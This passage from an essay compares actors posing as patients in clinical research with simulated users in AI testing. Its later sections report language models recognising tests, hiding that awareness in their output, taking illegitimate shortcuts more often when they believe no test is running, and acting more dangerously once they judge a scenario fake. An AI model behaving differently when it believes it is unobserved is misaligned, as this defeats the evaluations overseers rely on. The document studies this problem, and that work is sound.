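In about two thirds of the disagreements, the actor gave credit for something the reviewer could not find in the transcript. Luck and Peabody attribute this to their instruction to give the physician the benefit of the doubt, though unclear speech on the recordings may also have contributed. The effect on the totals was small. According to the line they fitted to the 40 visits, a physician who did 60% of the items would have been credited with about 62%. A further 287 items from the physical examination could not be compared because a sound recording does not show, for example, whether a physician looked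 at a patient's fingers.

The 91% agreement is good evidence that the actors judged the visits accurately, but not that they resembled patients. An actor could play the part unconvincingly and still fill in the checklist correctly, and physicians reported spotting the actor in 27 of the 40 recorded visits. The agreement therefore doesn't show that real patients would have received the same care.

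The same confusion can easily arise with simulated users. For VERA-MH, Bentley and colleagues had clinicians check a judge model's verdicts on simulated conversations. Such a check shows whether the judge model assessed those conversations correctly, but not whether a person at risk would have written what the simulated user wrote.

### How actors differ from patients

Several differences are built into the method, and they don't all push in the same direction.

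#### A single visit

An actor normally sees each clinician once. A clinician may reasonably treat a cough with something simple and order tests only if it persists, particularly in polluted cities such as Patna and Mumbai, where chronic coughs are common. Counting that first visit as a failure would make care look worse than it is. Aujla and colleagues call this "first-visit bias". Luck and Peabody tried to limit it by choosing cases that needed immediate action. Daniels and colleagues doubt that it explains the poor results for tuberculosis, because the clinicians weren't following any recognisable wait-and-see plan. Many gave combinations of drugs, including some that can mask the symptoms of tuberculosis.

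In 2018, Das and colleagues tested the point directly, though on a very small scale, by sending actors with the basic tuberculosis case to 16 practitioners in Delhi. Half the practitioners were trained in biomedicine and half in alternative traditions such as Ayurveda. Whenever a practitioner asked an actor to return, the actor did so and claimed to have taken the medicine without improving. Some practitioners did not remember the actor from two or three days earlier and asked why they had come. After two rounds, the team told the actors to ask on the third visit whether there was anything to worry about.

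Das and colleagues rightly conclude that a single visit does not usually misrepresent the course of care, since most practitioners never ordered the right test. But their counts show that the extra visits made a difference. Only one of the 16 practitioners ordered a chest X-ray on the first visit. By the third, four had done so unprompted, and two more did so when prompted by the actor's question. The failure rate fell from 15 in 16 to 10 in 16. With so few practitioners, the size of the change is very uncertain, but its direction fits first-visit bias.

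Which of these rates applies to real patients depends on how they behave. The actors came back exactly when told to and complied with every safe request. Many real patients switch to another clinician when a treatment fails, or delay the next step in their care. Administrative data from Mumbai suggest that some patients with a voucher for a free X-ray waited up to six months to use it.

#### No physical signs

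Actors can't fake a broken leg or a pregnancy, and researchers can't ask them to undergo surgery or an intimate examination, so studies that use actors as patients can't cover these cases.

When an actor can play the case, the lack of physical signs probably lowers the measured quality of care, because the clinician has less information than with a visibly ill patient. Aujla and colleagues raise this concern about a study in Malawi, in which actors described symptoms of a sexually transmitted disease they didn't have. The actors slipped away in 5 of 20 consultations.

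Some evidence suggests that an actor's appearance matters little in tuberculosis cases. Daniels and colleagues tested whether an actor's age, sex, height, weight or body mass index helped to predict whether Indian clinicians ordered a test, and found no significant effect. All the differences between individual actors together explained at most 13% as much of the variation as the case, the city and the type of clinic did. But the actors all came from a healthy working population and differed only slightly in build, so the analysis can't show how clinicians would treat a patient wasted by tuberculosis.

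#### A clear story

Researchers write the actors' scripts so that they don't mislead clinicians. Kwan and colleagues point out that real patients forget when a symptom began, mention the wrong thing first or give a confused account. A clear story should make diagnosis easier, and so make clinicians look better at it than they are.

This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The closest comes from the Indian studies, where clinicians were generally more likely to order tuberculosis tests when the actor brought an abnormal X-ray or a positive laboratory report. Better information evidently changed what they did, so worse information might too. But a script can be clearer than a real patient's account and still require the clinician to ask more questions. For example, an actor may hold back the night sweats until asked, while a worried patient may mention them straight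 away.

#### More schooling

Actors have to memorise a script, improvise around it and recall the visit in detail. They typically have at least a secondary education, while many people with tuberculosis have primary schooling or less. If clinicians make more effort with educated patients, or understand them better, the actors will receive better care than the people they represent.

The evidence on this is weak. The analysis of individual actors only compares educated actors with one another, so it can't settle the question. Kwan and colleagues describe the same problem in research on discrimination. In two Indian cities, 22 male and female actors received equally good tuberculosis care, but poor or illiterate men and women might still be treated differently from each other. The team did find that the actors' characteristics matched those of patients at private clinics in Indian cities, which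 strengthens the evidence for those clinics but not for others.

#### The net effect

The single visit and the missing signs probably make care look worse, while the clear story and the schooling probably make it look better. Nobody can work out the net effect without knowing how large each one is. Aujla and colleagues found two studies, in Malawi and Kenya, that compared actors' reports with those of observers who watched real consultations. The actors recorded correct care about as often as the observers did, or less often. This is only weak evidence that the first two effects are larger, because the observers watched different consultations with different patients, and clinicians tend to do better when someone is watching.

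### Actors and patients as judges

In *Comparison of Primary Care Patients' and Unannounced Standardized Patients' Perceptions of Care*, Altshuler, Fisher and colleagues (2023) compared how real patients and unannounced actors rated their care at an urban public hospital. Eleven items appeared on both the hospital's patient satisfaction survey and the checklist the actors completed. Real patients gave significantly higher ratings on 10 of them.

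Altshuler and colleagues suggest that actors may be more objective. They could be, since patients who depend on a doctor have reasons to be polite that actors don't. But the patients and the actors rated different visits. An actor always arrives as a stranger, for example, whereas a patient may be rating a doctor they have known and liked for years. Some of the difference in ratings could reflect differences in the care itself.

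*Comparison of patient exit interviews with unannounced standardised patients* covers 3,526 people receiving HIV treatment at clinics in Lusaka, Zambia. Before their appointments, 1,111 of them volunteered for a brief training session that explained each item in the exit survey. They were more likely than the other 2,415 to report a negative experience. Both groups were real patients, so acting can't explain the difference. The training probably taught them what to notice or made them more willing to complain, though people who volunteer may also be more critical to begin with. Actors receive far more training than this, so some of the gap at Altshuler's hospital probably reflects training as well.

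*The Validity of Using Analogue Patients in Practitioner–Patient Communication Research* (van Vliet, van der Wall and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 34 studies in which people watched a consultation on video and rated the clinician as if they were the patient. Across the 20 studies in its meta-analysis, the average rating was 54 on a scale from 0 to 100. An earlier meta-analysis of real patients' satisfaction had found an average of 80.

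The 26-point difference is an imperfect measure of how viewers differ from patients, because in many of the studies the researchers had scripted some of the clinicians to be cold, distant or uncertain, which would lower the average whoever was watching. A study that van Vliet and colleagues discuss but did not include offers a better comparison, because viewers and patients rated the same consultations. On a scale from 1 to 6, the patients gave an average of 5.8 and the viewers 4.0. Converted to the 0–100 scale, that is 96 against 60, a wider gap of 36 points.

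The viewers weren't necessarily wrong, because when nearly every patient gives nearly the top mark, the patients' ratings can't separate good clinicians from mediocre ones. Viewers' ratings spread out more, and in the same study they correlated with the patients'. Viewers and patients also tend to like the same things, such as empathy and a focus on the patient's own concerns. Viewers may therefore be useful for ranking clinicians, even though their average rating is a poor estimate of patient satisfaction. But the choice of viewers matters. Many of the studies relied on students, and in one of them the students' impressions were unrelated to the satisfaction of the much older patients.

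Actors were harsher than patients in Altshuler's study and slightly generous to physicians in the California recordings. Both results can hold because they concern different judgements. A transcript can settle whether a doctor asked about smoking, but whether the doctor listened well depends partly on the rater's standards, which training changes.

### The average clinician and the average patient

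Even a perfect actor can misjudge the quality of care that the average patient receives, as Kwan and colleagues illustrate with a village that has two doctors. One provides care of quality 0 and the other care of quality 100. An actor who visits both will report an average of 50. But the average patient receives care of quality 80 if 80% of the villagers go to the good doctor, and 20 if 80% go to the bad one.

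In general, let *q* be a clinician's quality and *n* the number of patients the clinician sees. Then:

average over patients = average over clinicians + Cov(*n*, *q*) / mean of *n*

The covariance Cov(*n*, *q*) is positive when better clinicians see more patients and negative when they see fewer. If better and worse clinicians are equally busy, the two averages are equal. Visits by actors measure *q* but not *n*, so they can't show on their own whether the correction is positive or negative.

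In Patna, Kwan and colleagues used the number of people in the waiting room when the actor arrived as a rough measure of *n*. Weighting visits by this number raised the share of tuberculosis cases managed correctly, which means that patients there were more likely to visit the better clinicians. It barely changed the share given unnecessary antibiotics.

The number of people in a waiting room is a crude measure of how many patients a clinician sees, as Kwan and colleagues acknowledge. A slow and careful doctor can have a long queue without seeing more patients in a day, which would exaggerate the effect of the weighting. The numbers should also be specific to the illness, because a clinician who is popular for back pain may see few people with a cough. Researchers in rural China dealt with this by asking households whom they would visit if they had a cough for two or three weeks. This works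 where there are few clinicians, but in a city with 20,000, a household survey of any reasonable size would find no patients for most of them. Kwan and colleagues know of no good general estimate of how quality relates to patient numbers.

This is a composition error in the tested parties rather than the users, and tests of chatbots can have it too. An average over the nine chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues audited counts each one equally, although people use some far more than others. To estimate the risk to a typical user, one would have to know how many conversations each chatbot has with people like those in the test.

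### Is it a gold standard?

Luck and Peabody thought that their results might justify treating actors as a "gold standard" for checking other measures, and Kwan and colleagues say that the method now has that reputation. But Aujla and colleagues found that none of three methods was clearly superior: actors, direct observation, and interviews with patients or clinicians after the visit. They reviewed 13 studies from low- and middle-income countries that compared at least two of these methods, along with eight earlier reviews, including one by Kwan and colleagues.

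Their case rests partly on the methods' different strengths. Observers can watch any kind of consultation, including emergencies that no actor could play, but they may wait a long time for a rare condition. Patients remember disrespectful treatment well but are bad at noticing technical details. Their case also rests on how much the methods disagree. In the Kenyan study, actors and observers agreed in 95% of visits on some items but in only 37% on others.

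Low agreement between actors and observers is a weaker objection to actors than it may appear, because the two studies that compared them item by item used different consultations for each method. Clinicians could have treated the two patients differently. The review shows that there is too little evidence to identify the best method, not that the methods are equally good. For the narrow question of whether a clinician recognised a particular disease, it is hard to see what could replace a patient whose diagnosis is known. Aujla and colleagues list this among the method's advantages.

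Das and colleagues, several of whom helped develop the method for tuberculosis, defend it on different grounds. They see an actor as a way to find out what a clinician would do if a patient behaved in a certain way. How often patients behave that way is a separate question, to be answered by observing real consultations. They reject the idea that an actor is a substitute for a real patient, and ask which real patients the actor would have to resemble.

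That is a good description of the Beijing experiment, where the "if" was a patient who would buy the medicine elsewhere. It fits less well with how researchers often use results from actors. Daniels and colleagues, four of whom also wrote the later paper, had said that unannounced actors give accurate measures of the care real patients with similar symptoms would receive. Saying that clinicians correctly diagnose fewer than half of cases also sounds like a claim about real patients. To support that claim with the actors' results, a researcher needs to know how often real patients present as the actors do and which clinicians they see.

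## When the tested party recognises the test

An actor can measure ordinary care only if the clinician believes the actor is a real patient. Physicians reported spotting the actor in 27 of the 40 Californian recordings, while the reported detection rate in some other studies is zero. These rates differ partly because researchers check for suspicion in different ways.

### How often clinicians spot actors

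Some researchers count a test as recognised only when the tested party says so. *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine* describes ten actors who consulted Chinese doctors online in 2022. No doctor voiced suspicion, so the researchers counted the detection rate as zero. But a doctor who suspects an actor may well continue the consultation without mentioning it.

Asking clinicians directly turns up more suspicion. In 2003 and 2004, 18 actors portraying symptoms of depression or of a milder reaction to stress made 298 unannounced visits to 152 primary care physicians in three US cities. Within two weeks of each visit, the physician filled in a form asking whether they had suspected an actor during the past fortnight. Physicians unambiguously detected the actor in 5% of visits and had at least some suspicion in 23.6%. The form may have prompted some of this suspicion, since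 a physician who receives one is likely to think back over recent patients for an odd one. Only suspicion that arose before or during a visit could have changed it, and physicians correctly identified the actor that early in 12.8% of visits.

None of these figures shows whether physicians can tell actors from patients, because a physician who suspected everybody would detect every actor. Interpreting a detection rate also requires the false-alarm rate, the share of genuine patients whom physicians wrongly suspect.

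*Identification of simulated patients by interns in a casualty setting* (Sanson-Fisher, Gordon and Saunders, 1988) measured both. The 54 interns worked in the casualty department of a large urban hospital and had agreed to see actors among their patients. At the end of each two-day period, they reported any patients they thought might be actors.

| Intern's judgement | Actors (152 consultations) | Genuine patients (328 consultations) |
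|---|---|---|
| Definitely an actor | 12 (7.9%) | 8 (2.4%) |
| At least probably an actor | 36 (23.7%) | 37 (11.3%) |

By the looser standard, about half of the interns' suspicions were wrong, and some of the 36 correct identifications were probably lucky guesses. Suppose that interns who noticed nothing odd about an actor still suspected the actor 11.3% of the time, as they did with genuine patients. If *r* is the share of actors they really recognised, then *r* + (1 − *r*) × 11.3% = 23.7%, so *r* is about 14%. The raw detection rate of 23.7% would then overstate recognition by more than half.

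Aujla and colleagues report that in recent studies from low- and middle-income countries, clinicians' detection rates for actors posing as patients were 0 to 5%, and their false-alarm rates, for real patients suspected of being actors, were 1 to 6%. If the two ranges describe similar clinicians, they suspected actors no more often than real patients. That would be much better evidence that the disguise worked than a low detection rate alone.

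### What being watched does to clinicians

Health workers know they are being tested when an observer is in the consulting room. In 2002, researchers in Benin visited the same 55 health facilities twice. They first sent actors, women who brought healthy children and described a fever, and then sent observers to watch real consultations. According to Aujla and colleagues, quality indicators were a median of 16.4 percentage points higher under observation than with the actors. Differences on individual indicators ranged from 1.7 points lower to 61.1 points higher.

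The gap was much larger among health workers trained in the guidelines used for scoring, with a median of 29.7 points against 3.1 for the others. This makes sense, because an observer can only prompt people to do what they already know how to do. But the actors made just 54 visits, and the observers watched different children with different illnesses. Depending on how the researchers adjusted for such differences, the overall median gap ranged from 7.8 to 22.9 points.

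Two other studies in Aujla's review found smaller effects. In Tanzania, researchers compared patients' accounts of their care before and after the observers arrived. Quality rose by 13 points, from a little over 50%, but returned to its old level after 10 to 15 observed consultations. In Ethiopia, the medical records of observed and unobserved children differed very little. But those records often credited health workers with things they hadn't done, which would tend to hide a real difference.

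Suspecting that a patient is an actor is a much weaker cue than having an observer in the room. The American physicians rarely believed that their suspicions had affected what they did, but they referred actors to mental health professionals more often when they strongly suspected them. Their antidepressant prescribing and follow-up did not differ. Since only one of several outcomes changed, the difference may be due to chance.

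In *Comparing Announced with Unannounced Standardized Patients for Assessing Diagnostic Error*, Schwartz, Weiner and Binns-Calvey (2011) tried to estimate the effect of knowing for certain that a patient is an actor. They reanalysed two studies that used the same actors and cases. In one, 111 qualified internists received unannounced actors in their own practices. In the other, 59 final-year medical students examined announced actors at a testing centre. The internists did worse on all three measures. For example, their odds of planning appropriate care were 0.43 times the students' odds. If 70% of the students had planned appropriate care, about 50% of the internists would have done so at that ratio.

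The team treats this as a lower bound on the effect of announcing the actor, because qualified doctors should be at least as competent as students. That is too confident, since the students were at a centre built for such exercises, while the internists had other patients to see. The comparison shows that a clinician's examination score can be a poor guide to ordinary practice, but awareness of the test may account for only part of the difference.

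### Mixing aware and unaware visits

Let *d* be the share of test interactions in which the tested party is aware of the test. Then:

observed rate = (1 − *d*) × unaware rate + *d* × aware rate

Suppose a clinician or chatbot does harm in 4% of interactions when unaware of being tested and in 1% when aware. If *d*, the share of test interactions recognised as tests, is 25%, the test will show a harm rate of 3.25%.

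Calculating the unaware rate from the observed rate requires the aware rate, which researchers seldom know. But the aware rate can't be negative, so the unaware rate can be no higher than the observed rate divided by 1 − *d*. In the example this gives a ceiling of 4.3%, close to the true rate. If *d* were 90%, the observed rate would be 1.3% and the ceiling would be 13%. A test that nearly everyone recognises therefore provides very little evidence of how people behave when they don't recognise it.

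Researchers sometimes discard the visits in which the clinician recognised the actor. In *Use of Simulated Patients to Evaluate Combined Oral Contraceptive Dispensing Practices*, pharmacists were to telephone the research team whenever they suspected an actor, so that it could remove the visit. This leaves only visits in which the pharmacist suspected nothing, and these may not be typical of all visits.

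Discarding the visits in which clinicians recognise the actor removes the effect of awareness, but it biases the harm rate if clinicians recognise the actor more often in some cases than in others. Suppose half the visits involve a difficult case, in which unaware clinicians do harm 6% of the time, and half involve an easy case, in which they do harm 2% of the time. The correct average is 4%. If clinicians recognise the actor in 40% of the difficult visits and 10% of the easy ones, the remaining visits include too many easy cases and give a rate of 3.6%. If the two recognition rates are swapped, the remaining visits include too many difficult cases and give a rate of 4.4%.

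In the American trial, physicians in solo practice suspected actors more often than those in health maintenance organisations (large managed-care groups), so discarding the suspected visits would have under-represented solo practices. A clinician who asks more questions also has more chances to notice a flaw in the actor's story, so a researcher who drops recognised visits may also be dropping some of the best care.

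### How often models recognise a test

Researchers can ask a language model whether a conversation is a test, search what it writes for remarks about testing, or examine its internal activity. These methods give very different estimates of how often the model recognises a test.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models about 750 transcripts, 413 from tests and the rest from real use. They asked up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the output was likely to go to a user or to an evaluator. A model's score for a transcript was the share of its answers that pointed to a test. Depending on the model, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scored higher than a randomly chosen real one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The newest model from each of the three large American companies did better than its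 predecessors, and all three companies have since released stronger models.

A benchmark's average score on such questions can serve as a realism rating, but, like a clinician's detection rate, it needs to be checked against real cases. Three leading models gave some benchmarks average scores above 0.83, which makes those tests look very unrealistic. In a separate experiment by Li and colleagues, however, six models judged real coding sessions using two questions and mistook the sessions for tests about half the time. A score of 0.5 on a simulated conversation would therefore not indicate poor realism if real conversations of the same kind also scored 0.5.

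Li and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on how often models notice a test unprompted, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one otherwise. This assumes that models answer the questions honestly, which nobody has tested. Most of their test transcripts were short questions and answers, so the results don't show how often a model recognises a simulated user over 20 or 30 turns.

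Researchers who search for unprompted remarks must again decide whether to count probable detection or only definite detection. The scoring guide in *Value Leakage* (2026) counts hedged remarks such as "this might be a test" and has separate levels for clearer recognition. A researcher who counts only confident statements will report a lower rate of recognition for the same transcripts.

Many suspicions also go unstated. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic introduced in April 2026, reports that in 6.5% of turns in simulated test conversations, the model's internal activity indicated awareness of a test but its output did not. Another 1.1% of turns contained an open statement, and 9.4% were unclear. Leaving aside the unclear turns, a search of the text alone would have missed about six out of seven cases. The summary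 also reports internal signs of awareness in about 29% of whole transcripts.

Later Claude models seem to be more aware. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 said it suspected it was being tested significantly more often than its predecessors did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a figure for the more recent Claude Mythos 5.2 of 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. A transcript counts towards the 43% only if it has internal signs of awareness that the judge can connect to a concrete choice the model made. This condition is stricter than the one behind the 29% for Mythos Preview, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the stricter condition would, if anything, make an increase look smaller.

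### What gives a simulation away

The user's manner is one clue that a conversation is a test. For each of six models, Li and colleagues searched for the set of questions that best separated tests from real use. For four of them, the best set included a question about whether the exchange felt natural, with spontaneous phrasing, an informal tone or follow-ups that reacted to what came before. Simulated users who write carefully planned messages probably seem unnatural by this measure. The early simulated users in VERA-MH, whose messages contained asterisks and profuse thanks, must have been easy to spot.

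Some of the clues come from the assistant's replies, not from the user. In the experiment on real coding sessions, about 11% of the variation in scores depended on which model had written those replies. Every judge rated the sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The effect persisted when Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the last few messages, which matters for tests that replay real conversations.

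Models also differ in which clues they treat as evidence of a test. On a benchmark of realistic professional tasks, GPT-5.4 more often set aside explicit signs of testing and focused on the task itself, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more often treated those signs as decisive. A change that makes a simulation seem real to one model may therefore have little effect on another.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes an automated audit in which, as in Petri, one model simulates both the user and the surroundings. Each model under test goes through about 4,100 sessions based on some 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. Anthropic lists realism among the audit's potential blind spots, because the scenarios are not a sample of real use and may unfold differently from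 it. Flaws in the simulated computer systems can also show the model that it is being tested. The company bases some sessions on real internal ones, but sparingly, partly because one model's transcript looks out of place to another model.

A long simulation can fail to convince the model being tested, even when it appears to have worked. In one audit scenario, Mythos 5.1 spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become heavily dependent on it. The model declined to make major decisions for the user and kept recommending friends, family and a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, yet a program that translates the model's internal activity into words described the exchange as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". The model briefly considered in its written reasoning whether the scenario was a roleplay or a test, but only much later. Anyone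 reading just the replies would have taken them as good evidence of how the model treats dependent users. Such translations can be wrong, and Anthropic chose this example because it was interesting, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

### What models do when they suspect a test

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and another which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. The first result may understate the effect of awareness, because the models that made no such statement may include many that were also aware of the test.

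A more direct approach is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a coding task that offered an illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

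This was a quick experiment on one task, which peralice picked because it had been the most informative in earlier work, and it involved no simulated user. The 34% may also mix aware and unaware runs, in which case the unaware rate would be higher. But the gap between the two models was 46 points with the line added and 23 without it. That matters for anyone ranking them, because two models that respond differently to a test can score very differently even if they treat real users alike.

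Researchers can also lower a model's awareness of being tested by suppressing the internal activity associated with it. Li and colleagues cite several studies, including Anthropic's reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in which such interventions changed safety-relevant behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a check on this method in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, so they knew what result the method should produce. Adjusting the model's internal activity then made it behave during a test as it did with real users.

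Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Anthropic examined transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of Mythos 5.1. In some, the model behaved well while internally treating the situation as a test. In others, it internally treated the situation as a fake set up to see whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5, an earlier model, was significantly more willing than Mythos 5.1 to take dangerous actions once it had concluded that its surroundings were simulated. A model that treats a scenario as fiction may do things it would not do to a real person, in which case the test overstates the harm rate.

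As cheema complains, Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction, so the 43% figure can't be used to correct the audit's harm rate. With *d* at 43%, the formula limits the harm rate in unaware conversations to 1.75 times the rate in the whole audit, but only if the internal measurements caught every conversation in which awareness made a difference.

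Evaluators have sometimes withheld a result because the model seemed to recognise the test. Anthropic withheld the full results of three families of extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder, for Claude Haiku 4.5. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the model often said it was being tested in all three. Because the tests were variations on so few scenarios, Anthropic expected the model to be aware throughout, even when it did not say so. Withholding the full results is more defensible than removing only the transcripts in which the model said it was being tested, which would have left in those where it knew but did not say so and made them look unaffected. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator also declined to issue an assessment of a model that appeared to recognise the test.

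### Rare actors and routine simulations

A clinician in ordinary practice may meet one actor a year. If an intern with the "definite" rates in the table above saw 3,000 genuine patients and one actor, the intern would mistake about 73 patients for actors and have an 8% chance of catching the real one. It is therefore sensible for a clinician to treat everyone as a patient. Sanson-Fisher and colleagues also saw little sign that practice improves detection. When 32 of the interns met the same cases again at the end of the year, played by different actors, their detection rates had barely changed.

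During training, a language model can encounter thousands of artificial tasks and simulated users, and if it guesses that its output is being scored, it is often right. At the start of one stage of Mythos 5.1's training, the model's output referred to a grader in most of the longer coding exercises, even though Anthropic counted only exercises whose instructions did not mention one. That rate stayed roughly constant during the stage. In exercises about safety and good conduct, it was around 5% by the end. Li and colleagues report a much steeper trend in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose open statements about being evaluated rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training.

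Tanzanian clinicians got used to their observers within 15 consultations, but a model normally starts each test conversation with no memory of the last one. Even thousands of audit sessions therefore won't make it more or less suspicious, unless developers later train on the transcripts. Anthropic generally avoids using the same prompts, tools and detailed scenario designs for testing as for training. This should stop a model from recognising a particular script, but it can't stop it from recognising habits that simulated users share across scripts.

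## Language models playing ordinary users, compared with people

Researchers can measure those shared habits by giving people and simulated users the same tasks with the same AI system. They have mostly done this with harmless requests, such as returning a purchase or asking about a headache.

### How a simulated user is built

Much of the evidence comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents with 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The agent is a language model that receives a set of rules, such as which orders a customer may return, and tools for reading and editing a database. A second language model, originally GPT-4, plays the customer.

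The customer model works from an instruction that the agent can't see. In one task the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or only the exchange, Davis wants whichever saves more money and wants to know both amounts. In the instruction, Davis is also in debt, sad and "very brief".

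After each message from the agent, the customer model reads the conversation so far, but not the agent's database queries, and writes a reply. Its wording is partly random, so the same instruction produces a somewhat different conversation each time. The conversation ends when the customer model writes a preset stop message. A program then checks whether the database has reached the one correct final state and whether the agent's messages included the information Davis asked for.

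Harm tests with simulated users have the same parts as τ-bench. In VERA-MH, a history and a level of suicide risk replace the shopping goal, and a judge model replaces the database check. But two features of τ-bench make its simulated customers unlike many real ones. Yao and colleagues rewrote each instruction until only one outcome was possible, so the customer always has a settled preference. The customer also can't decide against the goal because, as Chen (2026) points out in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, the customer model sends the stop message only once the goal is met.

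### People in place of the simulator

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in 165 tasks. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, producing 495 conversations. The team then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout. The table compares people with one of those models, GPT-4o.

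| Share of the customer's messages | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Containing a polite expression | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Changing approach or suggesting an alternative | 19.1% | 8.4% |

One task in the transcripts was to return an air purifier. The person playing the customer sent only a name and postcode, tried a username when that failed, and answered "I am not sure" when the agent asked which order it was. The exchange took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, finished in three, writing full sentences and confirming the order and the refund method unprompted. In an airline task where the agent had the wrong booking, the person repeated that it was the wrong reservation. GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to a booking that the agent had just said was for a different trip.

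Zhou and colleagues' User-Sim Index is the average of six scores out of 100. Four cover behaviour: communication style, how much information customers give and when, how they express doubt or ask for clarification, and how they react to errors. The fifth measures whether the simulator and people rate the agent similarly in a questionnaire. The sixth measures whether the agent succeeds about as often with the simulator as with people on tasks of similar difficulty.

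Each behaviour score averages several comparisons. If a feature has the value *M* for the simulator and *H* for people, the comparison gives:

score = 100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

For GPT-4o's short messages, the index is 100 × 2 × 1.0 / 30.0, or about 7. For politeness, it is about 48. A simulator twice as polite as people gets the same score as one half as polite, so the index measures how far a simulator is from people but not in which direction.

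The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Newer and more capable models were often no better at playing customers. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much later Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

A single index can also hide how well a simulator reproduces outcomes. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer, the agent's success matched its success with people as closely as one group of people matched another. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the fourth-lowest index of the 31 simulators, at 60.3, because it behaved so differently from people during the interactions. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 despite a much poorer match on success. For estimating a harm rate, the match in outcomes matters more, although unnatural behavior still matters if it reveals to the agent that it is being tested.

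The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", because simulated customers supply all the information early and stay pleasant when things go wrong.

The true gap could be larger. The team used a language model to screen the human conversations and kept only those in which the participant had followed the instructions with reasonable effort. This is sensible quality control, but it may have removed some of the confused or impatient behaviour that distinguishes people from simulators.

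The gap is also measured in database matches, which only roughly show whether the customer got what they wanted. When the automatic check recorded a failure, the person playing the customer considered the task successful 70.6% of the time. Having a simulated user rate the agent doesn't solve this. GPT-5.1 rated the agent slightly lower than people did on completing the task, but higher on seeming human, by 55% of the scale's range. Actors posing as patients tend to give harsher ratings than real patients, so testers can't assume that all stand-ins misjudge in the same direction.

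### Errors that cancel out

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a separate study on the shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They first changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of the tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and on 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who upgraded the simulator between two tests could easily mistake this nine-point rise for an improvement in the agent.

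To compare simulated users with people, the team first ran each task five times with GPT-4o in both roles. They then picked three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%, 18 in all. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four of these tasks.

*Calibration error* measures how far the simulated success rates are from the human ones across these levels of difficulty. Let *h* be the agent's success rate with people at one level, *s* its success rate with simulated users, and *w* the share of human conversations at that level. Then:

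calibration error = Σ*w*|*h* − *s*|

For American participants it was 15.1 percentage points. The simulation underestimated the agent on the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with the simulated customer but succeeded with 30.8% of people. It overestimated the agent on tasks of moderate difficulty, where the agent had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation but succeeded with only 39.0% of people.

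| American participants | Success with people | Success in simulation | Difference in points | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45.2% | 50.0% | +4.8 | 15.1 |
| Standard American English speakers | 50.6% | 50.0% | −0.6 | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English speakers | 39.4% | 50.0% | +10.6 | 20.3 |

For speakers of Standard American English, the simulated and human averages were almost identical, but the simulated rate was off by 11.7 points at a typical level of difficulty. The overestimates and underestimates cancelled out only because the study gave every level about the same weight. If most of a shop's customers brought the hardest kind of task, the simulation would be far too pessimistic.

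Calibration error takes absolute values so that errors in opposite directions don't cancel, but this discards the direction of each error. An error of 15 points could mean that the simulation's results were too optimistic everywhere, too pessimistic everywhere, or a mix of the two. In a harm test, results that are too optimistic everywhere would give false reassurance, and results that are too pessimistic everywhere would raise a false alarm. A mix might give the right overall rate but misidentify the dangerous cases. Testers therefore need the signed difference for each kind of case.

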